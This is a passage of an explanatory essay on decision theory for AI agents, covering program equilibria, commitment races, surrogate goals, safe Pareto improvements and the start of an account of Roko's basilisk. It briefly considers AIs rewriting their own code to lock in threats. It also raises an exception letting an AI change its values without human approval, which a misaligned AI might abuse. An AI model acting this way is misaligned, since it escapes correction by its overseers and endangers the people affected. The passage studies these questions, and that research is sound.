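In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player cooperates all the time and the other only 60 percent of the time. With the payoffs used above, the first player earns 1.8 on average and the second earns 3.4. The first player accepts this because any change to his program would make the other defect, leaving him with at most 1. For the same reason, he would accept any rate of cooperation from the other player above one third. Players who can read each other's code therefore still have to choose an agreement, and if they write their programs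 for different ones, they may get neither.

With more than two players, a program that simulates two opponents starts two simulations, each of which starts more, so the number grows faster than the random stopping can reduce it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) solves this by giving all the simulations the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop together. If the players share a public source of randomness, these programs can achieve the same wide range of payoffs as Tennenholtz's. The paper proves that simulation cannot achieve the full range without shared randomness, partly because two players may have to punish a third together while their separate simulations disagree about whether she has defected.

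### Learning that others are similar

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives cooperation between agents that can't read each other's code. It extends the AIXI model by placing the agent inside the world it predicts. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choices can be evidence about agents like itself. It then chooses much as an EDT agent would, and cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

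Meulemans and colleagues study agents that initially consider worlds with shorter descriptions more likely. A world with two similar agents is easier to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so an agent expects some similarity between itself and the other agent from the beginning. The researchers prove that this always produces a positive statistical connection between the agent's policy and its environment.

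But a positive connection may be too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. With the payoffs used here, an EDT agent cooperates only if her cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more than one third. Exact copies easily meet that condition, but the general result doesn't guarantee that merely similar agents will.

The result also requires the agent's initial hypotheses to include the true description of the world, including the agent itself and the other agents. To meet this requirement for a wide range of worlds, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. That equilibrium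 need not be cooperative. An agent that never cooperates gets no direct evidence of what similar agents would do if it cooperated.

### What the programmers have to get right

Programs can cooperate safely in a single prisoner's dilemma without being copies of each other, given some added assumptions. They must be able to read each other's true code, either search far enough for proofs or simulate each other, and cooperate when they find evidence that the other will. Hofstadter made the stronger claim that similar ability is enough, but this fails for programs, because two identical CUPODs defect against each other.

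One possible objection, that a rational agent would never be a CUPOD, raises the question of how the agent came to have its program. The program-game theorems leave that choice to the programmers. Conitzer and Oesterheld criticize this, and would like to see a learning system discover a cooperative program for itself. The theorems also don't show that the programmers must reject CDT. A CDT programmer facing someone who has submitted FairBot has an ordinary causal reason to submit FairBot too, because the other program will read hers and respond to it.

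Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They found the perfectly reliable exchange of source code especially artificial. Oesterheld noted that trading firms have good reason to hide their algorithms from competitors.

Even people who accept the rules of a program game often write poor programs for it. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries only checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. He remembered that the winning program contained those words but defected.

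## Are commitment races a real danger, and what has been proved about them?

Programs that read each other's code can escape the prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Agreeing on how to divide something is harder because each player wants the other to give way. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this conflict gives some agents a reason to commit as early as possible, before they know enough to do it well.

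His argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because by then it expects resisting to turn out worse. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. If you expect to meet agents like this, you gain by fixing your demand before they fix theirs, since they will adjust to it, and they have the same reason to commit early.

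Among people, concern for reputation usually keeps this in check. Kokotajlo argued that it might restrain AIs less, because an AI could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, could make more devastating threats, and might not expect to deal with many other powerful agents who would notice that it had backed down.

### A crash in Chicken

In one version of Chicken, two drivers each get 3 if both yield. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they crash and each get 0.

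Suppose you can bind yourself to dare, and the other driver will yield if she learns this before binding herself. Two drivers who haven't bound themselves both yield. If you think she has already committed with probability q, your expected payoffs are:

- commit to dare: 4 × (1 − q)
- stay uncommitted and yield: 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q), or 3 − 2q

Committing is better whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.4, committing is worth 2.4 and yielding is worth 2.2. If the other driver also thinks the probability is 0.4, she commits too, and you crash.

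Both drivers were wrong about each other in that case, but drivers with accurate beliefs can also crash. If each driver commits with probability one half and both know it, neither can gain by changing her strategy. They crash a quarter of the time and average a payoff of 2 each, but each would get 3 if both yielded.

A worse crash makes committing less tempting. If each driver lost 98 in a crash, you would commit only if q were below 1 in 100. The danger is therefore greatest with agents that don't much mind conflict, or that are very confident nobody has committed before them.

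### Two demands for 60 percent

Two AIs have to divide a resource that a fight between them would destroy. Each can lock in a demand for 60 percent before it can see whether the other has done the same. An AI that hasn't locked in a demand will accept 40 percent rather than fight, and if neither has locked one in, they will split the resource equally.

If an AI thinks the other AI has locked in its demand with probability r, it gets 60 × (1 − r) percent on average by locking in its own, and 40 × r + 50 × (1 − r) percent by waiting. Locking in is better when r is below one fifth. If both AIs think r is that low, both lock in, their demands add up to 120 percent, and they fight, although each would have preferred 40 percent to a fight. Learning about each other afterwards doesn't help, because neither can withdraw its demand.

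This can happen even if neither AI is trying to exploit the other. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but disagree about which requests are reasonable. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

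For example, suppose the first AI can get up to 10 units, and the second can get 10 units minus half of what the first gets. The Nash solution gives them 10 and 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7. If each AI insists on its share under the rule that favours it, no deal will satisfy both.

### What "first" means

In Kokotajlo's argument, what matters is the order in which agents learn about each other, which people who discuss these problems call logical time. Suppose one AI will bind itself in 2040 without having thought about its rival, and the rival works this out in 2035 and adapts its plans. The rival acts earlier by the clock but moves second in logical time, because it already knows about the commitment it is adapting to.

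An agent can therefore lose by understanding its opponent too well, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought much. Kokotajlo expected the pressure to commit early to be strongest between agents that never meet and bargain only by simulating each other, since they can't bluff. Updateless choice doesn't remove the problem, as Soto's trade-off showed. Kokotajlo compared adopting updateless choice to making many commitments at once.

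One commenter suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, because nobody would see her do it. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment to act on whatever you believed beforehand, and two blindfolded drivers can still crash.

Kokotajlo described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and did not say disaster was the likely outcome. By September 2020 he considered commitment races one of the most important problems to think about. The problem had also affected his own conduct. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he later said he was glad he had been unable to bind himself.

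### Would capable agents race?

Yudkowsky thought commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when someone appears to be committed. Suppose you and another player are splitting $10, you think $5 each is fair, and she demands $6. Under his proposal, you would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average, she then gets slightly less than $5, so she gains nothing by demanding more, however early she committed.

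The rule removes the incentive for an opponent who can foresee it. It does less against one who has already committed herself, perhaps because she sincerely believes $6 is fair. You both then get nothing about one time in six, so you average about $3.33, when you could have had $4 by giving in.

Derek Parfit described a similar risk in 1984. In his example, a slave whose master threatens to blow up their island makes himself into someone who ignores threats, and the master can see this. The change frees him and is worth making. Then the master briefly forgets that the man ignores threats, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die.

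Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that insisting on fairness solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the same policy or the other side chooses its demand in response to the agent's own. He found neither safe to assume. An agent that insists on fairness deliberately doesn't adjust to the other side's demand, so it can't be confident that the other side will adjust to its demand. Knowing that war is wasteful doesn't help much either, since a demand can be a good bet when an agent makes it and still lead to a war that both sides regret.

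Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations well. He was less confident that the AIs people build would be like that, because an expert asked for a theory of rationality would probably offer CDT, EDT or standard game theory. Dai doubted that anyone knew the solution even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he had only described properties a solution should have and could not derive one from first principles.

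In a later reply, Kokotajlo suggested that there may be no simple decision theory to find, and that any algorithm resembling CDT, EDT or UDT might do worse than ordinary human judgement among many different agents that learn about each other and can rewrite themselves. He was still fairly hopeful, because human societies mostly work. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it.

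Dai found this less reassuring. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, whereas a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over control.

DiGiovanni also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. But he wants people to study commitment races before AIs face them, because an AI could be good at other problems, including ordinary cooperation, without having learned to handle these races. Developers might also build a bad bargaining policy into an early system, or act too late to make its peaceful commitments credible.

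His reasons could hold even if races are unlikely, but only if human research can improve on what the AIs would work out for themselves, which nobody has shown.

### Races in ordinary time

Economists have studied a version of the problem since the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can gain by limiting her own options. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) models two negotiators who can each pay a small cost to try to bind themselves to a demand. The paper rules out any strategy that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats this with the remaining strategies.

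If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes survive. In two of them one side gets everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds only with probability s below 1, a single outcome survives, in which conflict occurs with probability s², the chance that both attempts succeed if both sides try. At s = 0.9, the probability of conflict is 81 percent.

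This strongly supports the claim that rational bargainers can race into conflict, though it depends on how hard commitments are to undo. In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) describes a 1982 model by Crawford in which each side can back down at a cost that only it knows. If high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium still includes some chance of disagreement. But in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that agreement can also be immediate when backing down is costly, for bargainers who would renegotiate any plan that both could improve on. Kokotajlo's AIs can't renegotiate, because they have rewritten themselves to prevent it.

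### What conditional commitments can achieve

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves one for commitments in two-player games with finitely many actions. Before the game, each player may choose a device to act for her, and the device's action can depend on which device the other player chose.

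A commitment device's action can't depend on the other device's action, because such rules may contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a single set of commitment devices can produce every feasible combination of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as she would if punished, as in Tennenholtz's result for programs. Players remain free not to commit. In Chicken, this minimum payoff is 1, because a player can always yield.

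In their proof, each device names a joint plan and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices carry out the plan, and otherwise both use their fallbacks. Suppose both drivers name the plan "both yield", with daring as the fallback. Each gets 3 and would get at most 1 by naming a different plan, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both to name the plan in which the first driver dares and the second yields. If each driver names the plan she likes best, the plans don't match, so both devices dare and the drivers crash.

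The theorem therefore shows that conditional commitments can prevent a crash, but not that the players will choose compatible ones. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that so many equilibria make coordination important, and suggest that talking beforehand would often be enough. They also say that a fully developed model should let players commit gradually and observe each other's commitments only in part. A commitment race has both features, but in the theorem the players choose their devices simultaneously, so neither can be first.

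### When one side has a secret

Bargainers may also fight because one of them can't prove how strong it is. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study devices that can reveal a player's private information to some opponents and withhold it from others.

Their main example involves two countries disputing a territory. Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. If country 1 thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to be strong, its best offer is 0.3, which a strong country 2 rejects in favor of war.

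Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 2 would be willing to admit them if country 1 first committed to offer 0.8 to a strong rival and to leave the weak point alone. Both sides would then do better than in a war, since country 2 would get 0.8 instead of 0.7, and country 1 would get 0.2 instead of 0.1.

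DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can achieve any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player does at least as well as she could under punishment. The players must be able to verify what the others disclose and must share a trustworthy source of randomness. They must also start with the same beliefs about what private information each might have, and choose their devices simultaneously.

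An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), notes that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for this. It also leaves open how players would settle on one of several outcomes that each seem fair. The theorem deals with conflict caused by secrets, but Kokotajlo's race can occur between agents who have none.

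### A deadline before commitments bind

A participant in the MATS fellowship, with Clifton as mentor, proposed a protocol to make some races less dangerous. It has three basic rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period.
2. Before the period ends, you submit a sealed decision to keep or cancel your commitment, and you open it afterwards. Anyone who learns your decision early can cancel the commitment.
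3. Your decision may depend on another player's only if your deadline comes after hers.

Suppose Alice commits to dare at one second past noon, and Bob does the same a second later, before seeing her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. With a one-minute delay, both can see that Alice was first, and only Bob can make his decision depend on hers. He can submit "cancel if Alice keeps hers", which gives her a payoff of 4 and him a payoff of 1. A fourth rule lets Alice wait for a later offer from Bob, in case they can find an outcome that is better for both.

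The protocol has a worked example but no theorem. Bob may still insist on daring, hoping that Alice will back down. The parties also need a trusted system to record when each commitment is made, and must have no equally credible way to commit outside it. A player might evade the second rule by announcing her decision publicly and paying a reliable agent to submit it for her. The protocol does not remove the initial race to commit, since committing first is still an advantage.

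It does not help with races in logical time, where the agents may share no clock and have no contact. None of the formal models described here covers that case either. A model would have to let each agent choose how long to think about the other before binding itself, specify what each agent knows at each stage, and define what happens when each is trying to predict when the other will stop thinking. Without these definitions, nobody can prove that such races occur or that capable agents avoid them.

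The claim about ordinary bargaining is confirmed by the standards used for the earlier cases, but only under added assumptions, mainly that commitments are easy to make and hard to undo. The claim about logical time, which worried Kokotajlo most, has not been formalised.

### What people recommended

The argument has led to several pieces of advice, with uneven support:

- **Delay commitments.** Kokotajlo became more sceptical even of commitments that seemed good. Waiting helps everyone if everyone waits, but an agent that waits alone may have to accept 1 in Chicken or 40 percent of the resource. The case for delay is therefore stronger as a shared rule than as advice to a single bargainer.
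- **Think less about other agents at first.** Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could avoid studying what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good bargaining strategy. This might protect it from giving in too early. But two agents that both avoid learning about each other are back in the position of the blindfolded drivers, and no theorem shows that they will do better.
- **Make commitments conditional.** The folk theorems support this if the players choose compatible conditions. Kokotajlo warned that an agent still has to decide which exceptions to allow. While it thinks about them, it may discover that some opponent will threaten it regardless, and make an exception for that opponent.
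- **Leave the bargaining strategy to more capable AIs, but install safeguards first.** DiGiovanni favoured this approach, with safe Pareto improvements as the likely safeguard. It avoids committing now to a disputed idea of fairness, though it works only if the safeguards are credible before the AIs begin to bargain.

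## What happened when surrogate goals were turned into theorems?

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the safeguard DiGiovanni favoured, are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. SPIs are one of two research streams at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to its *Summer Update 2026*. DiGiovanni set out the plan for this research in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026).

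Surrogate goals began as an informal proposal about threats. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which had no theorems and was a runner-up for an AI alignment prize.

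### A threat against a platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten something she values. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, and makes sure Bob knows. She hopes he will threaten to make the sphere instead.

Suppose Bob demands $100 from Alice and threatens to burn down her barn, which is worth $1,000. Alice thinks there is a 5 percent chance he would do it. Refusing costs her $50 on average and paying costs $100, so she refuses. Now suppose she also dislikes the creation of a certain sphere as much as losing $1,000, and making it costs Bob slightly less than arson. He threatens to make the sphere instead, and she refuses for the same reason. He still carries out his threat one time in twenty, but her average loss, measured by what she originally cared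 about, falls from $50 to nothing.

If Bob were 20 percent likely to carry out his threat, Alice would pay the $100 with or without the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. Baumann wanted the change to be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", leaving threats as attractive as they were, because if it made them less profitable, Bob might punish Alice for adopting it, and he would aim the punishment at her original goals.

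Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal doesn't tile, meaning that it would not want to keep that goal. Once Alice hates spheres, she has a reason to protect herself from sphere threats with a second surrogate goal, or to stop caring about spheres so that nobody threatens to make them. Baumann answered that she could bind herself to keep her new values. He also thought a UDT agent would need no new values, since it could follow the policy of taking sphere threats seriously. A commenter on the post preferred a surrogate goal about something that occasionally happens naturally, so that the agent would have another reason to keep caring about it.

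### What Alice doesn't know about Bob

Baumann himself raised two further obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. People judge what an agent values partly by what it does. If Alice never uses resources to prevent spheres, Bob may not believe she cares about them, but if she does, she wastes those resources. An AI whose goals others could inspect might avoid this problem.

The other obstacle is private information. Bob may know that the sphere would cost him more than Alice supposes. If so, he will still threaten the barn. Alice can choose a surrogate goal that is cheaper to threaten, but that strengthens Bob's bargaining position.

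*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) works out this trade-off in a simple model. Bob's payoff from carrying out each threat varies with a standard deviation of 1, and Alice can't observe either payoff. If the two threats are equally attractive on average, Bob chooses the surrogate target half the time. If the surrogate threat is better for him by 2 on average, he chooses it 92 percent of the time, but the extra amount Alice expects to concede to a fully credible threat rises from about 0.3 to 1.0. The larger concession is worthwhile if the original threat is catastrophic, but may not be if it is mild. If Bob had no private information, Alice could redirect the threat while conceding almost nothing extra.

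### Two countries and a desert

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised the idea of surrogate goals in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, the players keep their own goals and give instructions to representatives who play for them.

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative, Alice or Bob, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim −5. Raising an army is therefore always the better choice, and by default both representatives do so. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

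The countries can do better by telling both representatives to raise no army and to bargain as if each side would still lose 3 if both demanded the desert.

| What the representatives do | Payoffs with armies | True payoffs under the new instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

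Oesterheld and Conitzer call a new game an SPI on the original if its outcome is certain to be at least as good for every player as the original game's would have been. Formally, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, where Π(Γ) is the outcome when the representatives play Γ and u gives the players' true payoffs. Neither country has to know what the representatives will do, or even assign probabilities to it.

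The result needs two assumptions about the representatives:

1. They never choose an option that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
2. They play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they become identical once you rename the options and rescale each player's payoffs.

The first assumption implies that Alice and Bob play the original game as if only the armed options existed. The game in their new instruction is isomorphic to this reduced game, so by the second assumption they demand the desert exactly when they would have demanded it before. Each row of the table therefore matches an old outcome with its replacement, and no replacement is worse for either country.

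Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is an SPI on another exactly when the outcomes can be matched in this way. They also show that SPIs can be program equilibria. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. Under their two assumptions, deciding whether a game has an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

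The second assumption is the worrying one because it requires Alice to fear a pretend war as much as a real one. A programmer might be able to build an AI with that fear, but another country would have to check that the fear was genuine. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain options.

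### Better than the default, but better than what else?

Oesterheld later noticed a gap in the argument. The theorem compares the new instruction with the default, and a country has other choices.

Suppose each representative by default demands the desert with probability one quarter, the game's symmetric equilibrium. Each country's expected payoff is then 0.75 by default and 1 under the new instruction. But Aliceland could announce that Alice will demand the desert with an army whatever happens. If Bob backs down, Aliceland gets 2. The theorem gives Aliceland no reason to prefer the SPI to that announcement. If Bobbesia makes a similar announcement, there will be a war.

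The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two ways to close the gap. Oesterheld considered the first, in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal before deciding on other commitments. The second is to find a change that improves on any strategy the players might start with, including an unconditional demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) takes the second approach.

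### Programs that renegotiate

In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first owner and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner might submit a program that accepts only their favourite slot, expecting the other to give way.

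A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and adds some steps:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, carry out the improvement.
4. Otherwise, play what the defaults would have played.

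Two stubborn assistants that both propose slot 3 as the improvement get 1 each instead of 0.

An owner who thinks stubbornness is the best strategy can keep it as the default. If the other program doesn't agree to the same improvement, adding renegotiation changes nothing, provided the other program doesn't punish her for it. If it does agree, she does at least as well as before. So as long as she expects no punishment, a renegotiating version of her strategy is at least as good as the original, whatever else she believes about the other program. This closes Oesterheld's gap if she also chooses to renegotiate when she expects it to make no difference.

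The owners might still propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, and that set may depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks from the overlap an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

They prove that, under assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees both players a minimum payoff when both use such programs. A player's minimum is her payoff in the efficient outcome she likes least, where an outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one player without harming another. In the scheduling game, each owner's minimum is 1, the payoff from giving way completely.

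Offering this minimum is safe because the other side could have had as much by conceding everything, so it has no reason to start a conflict to collect it. The protection is also modest. Suppose two AIs can split a resource in any proportion, and a war would destroy it and leave each AI with a payoff of −50. The worst efficient outcome for either AI is to get none of the resource, so the theorem guarantees each a payoff of 0, which spares them the damage of the war but doesn't promise them any of the resource. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the bound can't be raised in general, because there are always beliefs under which the players do no better.

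For someone mainly worried about catastrophic wars, that is still a valuable guarantee. By the standards used for the earlier cases, the claim that agents would each choose to take part is confirmed under added assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes three that remain in doubt:

- **No punishment.** A player must believe that the other side won't bargain harder against her because she renegotiates. The argument for this is that she can withhold the minimum from anyone who does. But an opponent might look only at whether she uses SPIs at all and make higher demands of everyone who does. The published program also offers the minimum without conditions, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but nobody has confirmed it formally.
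- **Simultaneous commitment.** The theorem has both players submit their programs at once, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
- **Checkable counterfactuals.** Each player must be able to verify how the other's program would have behaved against different opponents.

### Would they demand more?

An SPI makes conflict less harmful, and critics worry that agents will respond by demanding more. The desert example shows how. Suppose Alice realises that there will be no war and starts to bargain by the true payoffs. Demanding the desert now gives Aliceland 1 more than refraining, whatever Bob does. If she always demands it while Bob follows his instruction and demands it a quarter of the time, Aliceland averages 1.75 and Bobbesia 0.25. Bobbesia expected 0.75 by default, so the SPI has made it worse off.

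The theorem is still correct, because Alice has violated its second assumption. But Aliceland could get the same result without breaking any rule, by appointing a more aggressive representative once it knows an SPI is coming. Bobbesia can foresee this and refuse to take part.

CLR's researchers answer that agents should join an SPI only with partners who don't demand more because of it. They have two candidate tests for this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent of a resource from everyone passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 percent had it known that no SPI would protect it. In the setting that DiGiovanni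 and colleagues studied, the first test is enough given their assumptions about beliefs. Some researchers think the second is also necessary, but according to the agenda, the exact argument for it is unclear.

### Choosing among improvements

A game may have several SPIs, and the players may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already pointed out this selection problem, and the guaranteed minimum only partly solves it. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) measured how often the problem arises.

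They use token games, in which the players promise how they will act for each combination of symbols, and then each player writes down a symbol. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives her 0 and the first driver 8, and is never in her interest.

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Under similar promises, each gets 4 instead of 3 if both write "swerve", and −2 instead of the −9 for a crash if both write "dare". Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the token game is isomorphic to the original and the drivers should play it the same way. They can't just remove the crash, because that would change the game's structure and they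 might play it differently.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player. They counted the games that had an SPI, and those in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where the players' favourites conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing representatives, as with the desert | 6.4% | 0.2% |
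| Token games | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Token games where players can also destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Token games with payments between players | 46.3% | 8.4% |

Payments make SPIs far more common, though in 33 percent of all games the only SPIs they allow strictly benefit one player and leave the other no worse off. Payments also give the players more room to disagree about which SPI is best. With the original method, the players almost always agree, so the selection objection has little force there. But random games may not resemble the conflicts that worry CLR, and the researchers valued each SPI as if every outcome were equally likely.

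Their last method nearly always works. In a symmetric version of Chicken without the option to concede, the drivers promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay an outsider a total of 24, which leaves each as badly off as a crash would have. They sell the outsider the right to this payment before playing. If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers share the price, so they gain whatever happens, and the buyer takes an ordinary gamble.

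The method assumes that players can transfer any amount of value without loss, an assumption that may fit two companies better than two AIs on the brink of war. It also assumes that the players make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by first committing to play recklessly.

### Keeping the option open

CLR wants AI companies to avoid "lock-out", meaning anything that would prevent later AIs from using SPIs. An early AI or its developers might make a hasty commitment that rules out SPIs, or might remove other parties' reasons to agree to an SPI.

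The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, the AI could never get approval for a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, and thinks this would add very little risk. A misaligned AI might misuse the exception by deciding for itself that nobody was available, and none of the theorems addresses that danger. Another suggestion, adding good explanations of SPIs to the training data, seems safer. CLR also plans to write a checklist of risk factors for lock-out and to test current models for behaviour that would rule out SPIs.

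CLR is asking companies to keep the option of using SPIs open, not to adopt them now. DiGiovanni regards this as a less controversial request, and expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default unless something prevents it. Pushing harder could also backfire, for example by teaching models to put off commitments that would have made an SPI possible.

In the LessWrong discussion of the agenda, some readers doubted that even this much was needed. One asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni replied that they probably would, but might do so only after they or their developers had closed off the option. Another expected smart agents to settle on fair splits without SPIs. DiGiovanni answered, as in the debate over commitment races, that an opponent may already have committed itself while expecting a different policy.

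The open assumptions matter most for timing. Delaying, the usual advice about commitment races, would be wrong for SPIs in some cases. If agents have less reason to join an SPI when one side has already moved, a developer who waits may lose the chance by moving second. If the assumptions about punishment and checkable counterfactuals fail, surrogate goals may be the best remaining option, and they arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

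The order matters because an AI that already has a surrogate goal still has something to lose when it decides what to demand. People who set the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb the threats, have little reason to be moderate. If foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary, it would strengthen the case for adopting surrogate goals early. CLR's unpublished work suggests that the main argument for renegotiation doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but DiGiovanni says this still needs a more precise check.

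## What have people done on the strength of acausal reasoning?

Surrogate goals are a plan for AIs that nobody has built yet, but acausal reasoning has already affected what people publish, what they think an AI should be allowed to consider, which causes they favour and how they respond to threats. People who reason this way treat a choice as bearing on distant or hypothetical agents with whom they have no causal contact.

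### Roko's post

In July 2010, the LessWrong user Roko posted an argument about donations. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains it with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a future AI. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. If Alice knows the code, the threat can influence her before Bob exists. If Bob follows CDT, he would never carry out the threat, because by then Alice's decision is in the past. If he follows UDT or TDT (Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT), he might see his choice and Alice's prediction of it as linked, like the choices of two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma.

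Roko applied this to the kind of AI that Yudkowsky hoped someone would build, which would do what humanity would want after much more thought. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about this very argument would be the most likely targets, since they could best simulate the AI. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

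He also reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject from the site for several years. He thought, without yet having a proof, that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. Until someone had a better version of TDT and could "prove that formally", he said, people should avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to blackmail.

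Many outsiders took the ban as a sign that Yudkowsky believed Roko. In 2014 he denied this, saying he had thought Roko's version was plainly wrong and that nobody would benefit from reading it, but had feared that some variant of it might work. This justification depends on very little decision theory, since any chance of harm is enough if the benefit is zero. But it leaves out the harm done by the ban, which drew attention to the idea and stopped LessWrong's users from explaining in public that most of them rejected it. For several years the main source on the affair was an outside website, RationalWiki, whose editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's programme.

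### Why the threat fails

The simplest objection is that punishing people for past decisions uses the AI's resources and gains it nothing. This argument relies on CDT, and Yudkowsky accepted that it won't satisfy people who reject CDT in the prisoner's dilemma.

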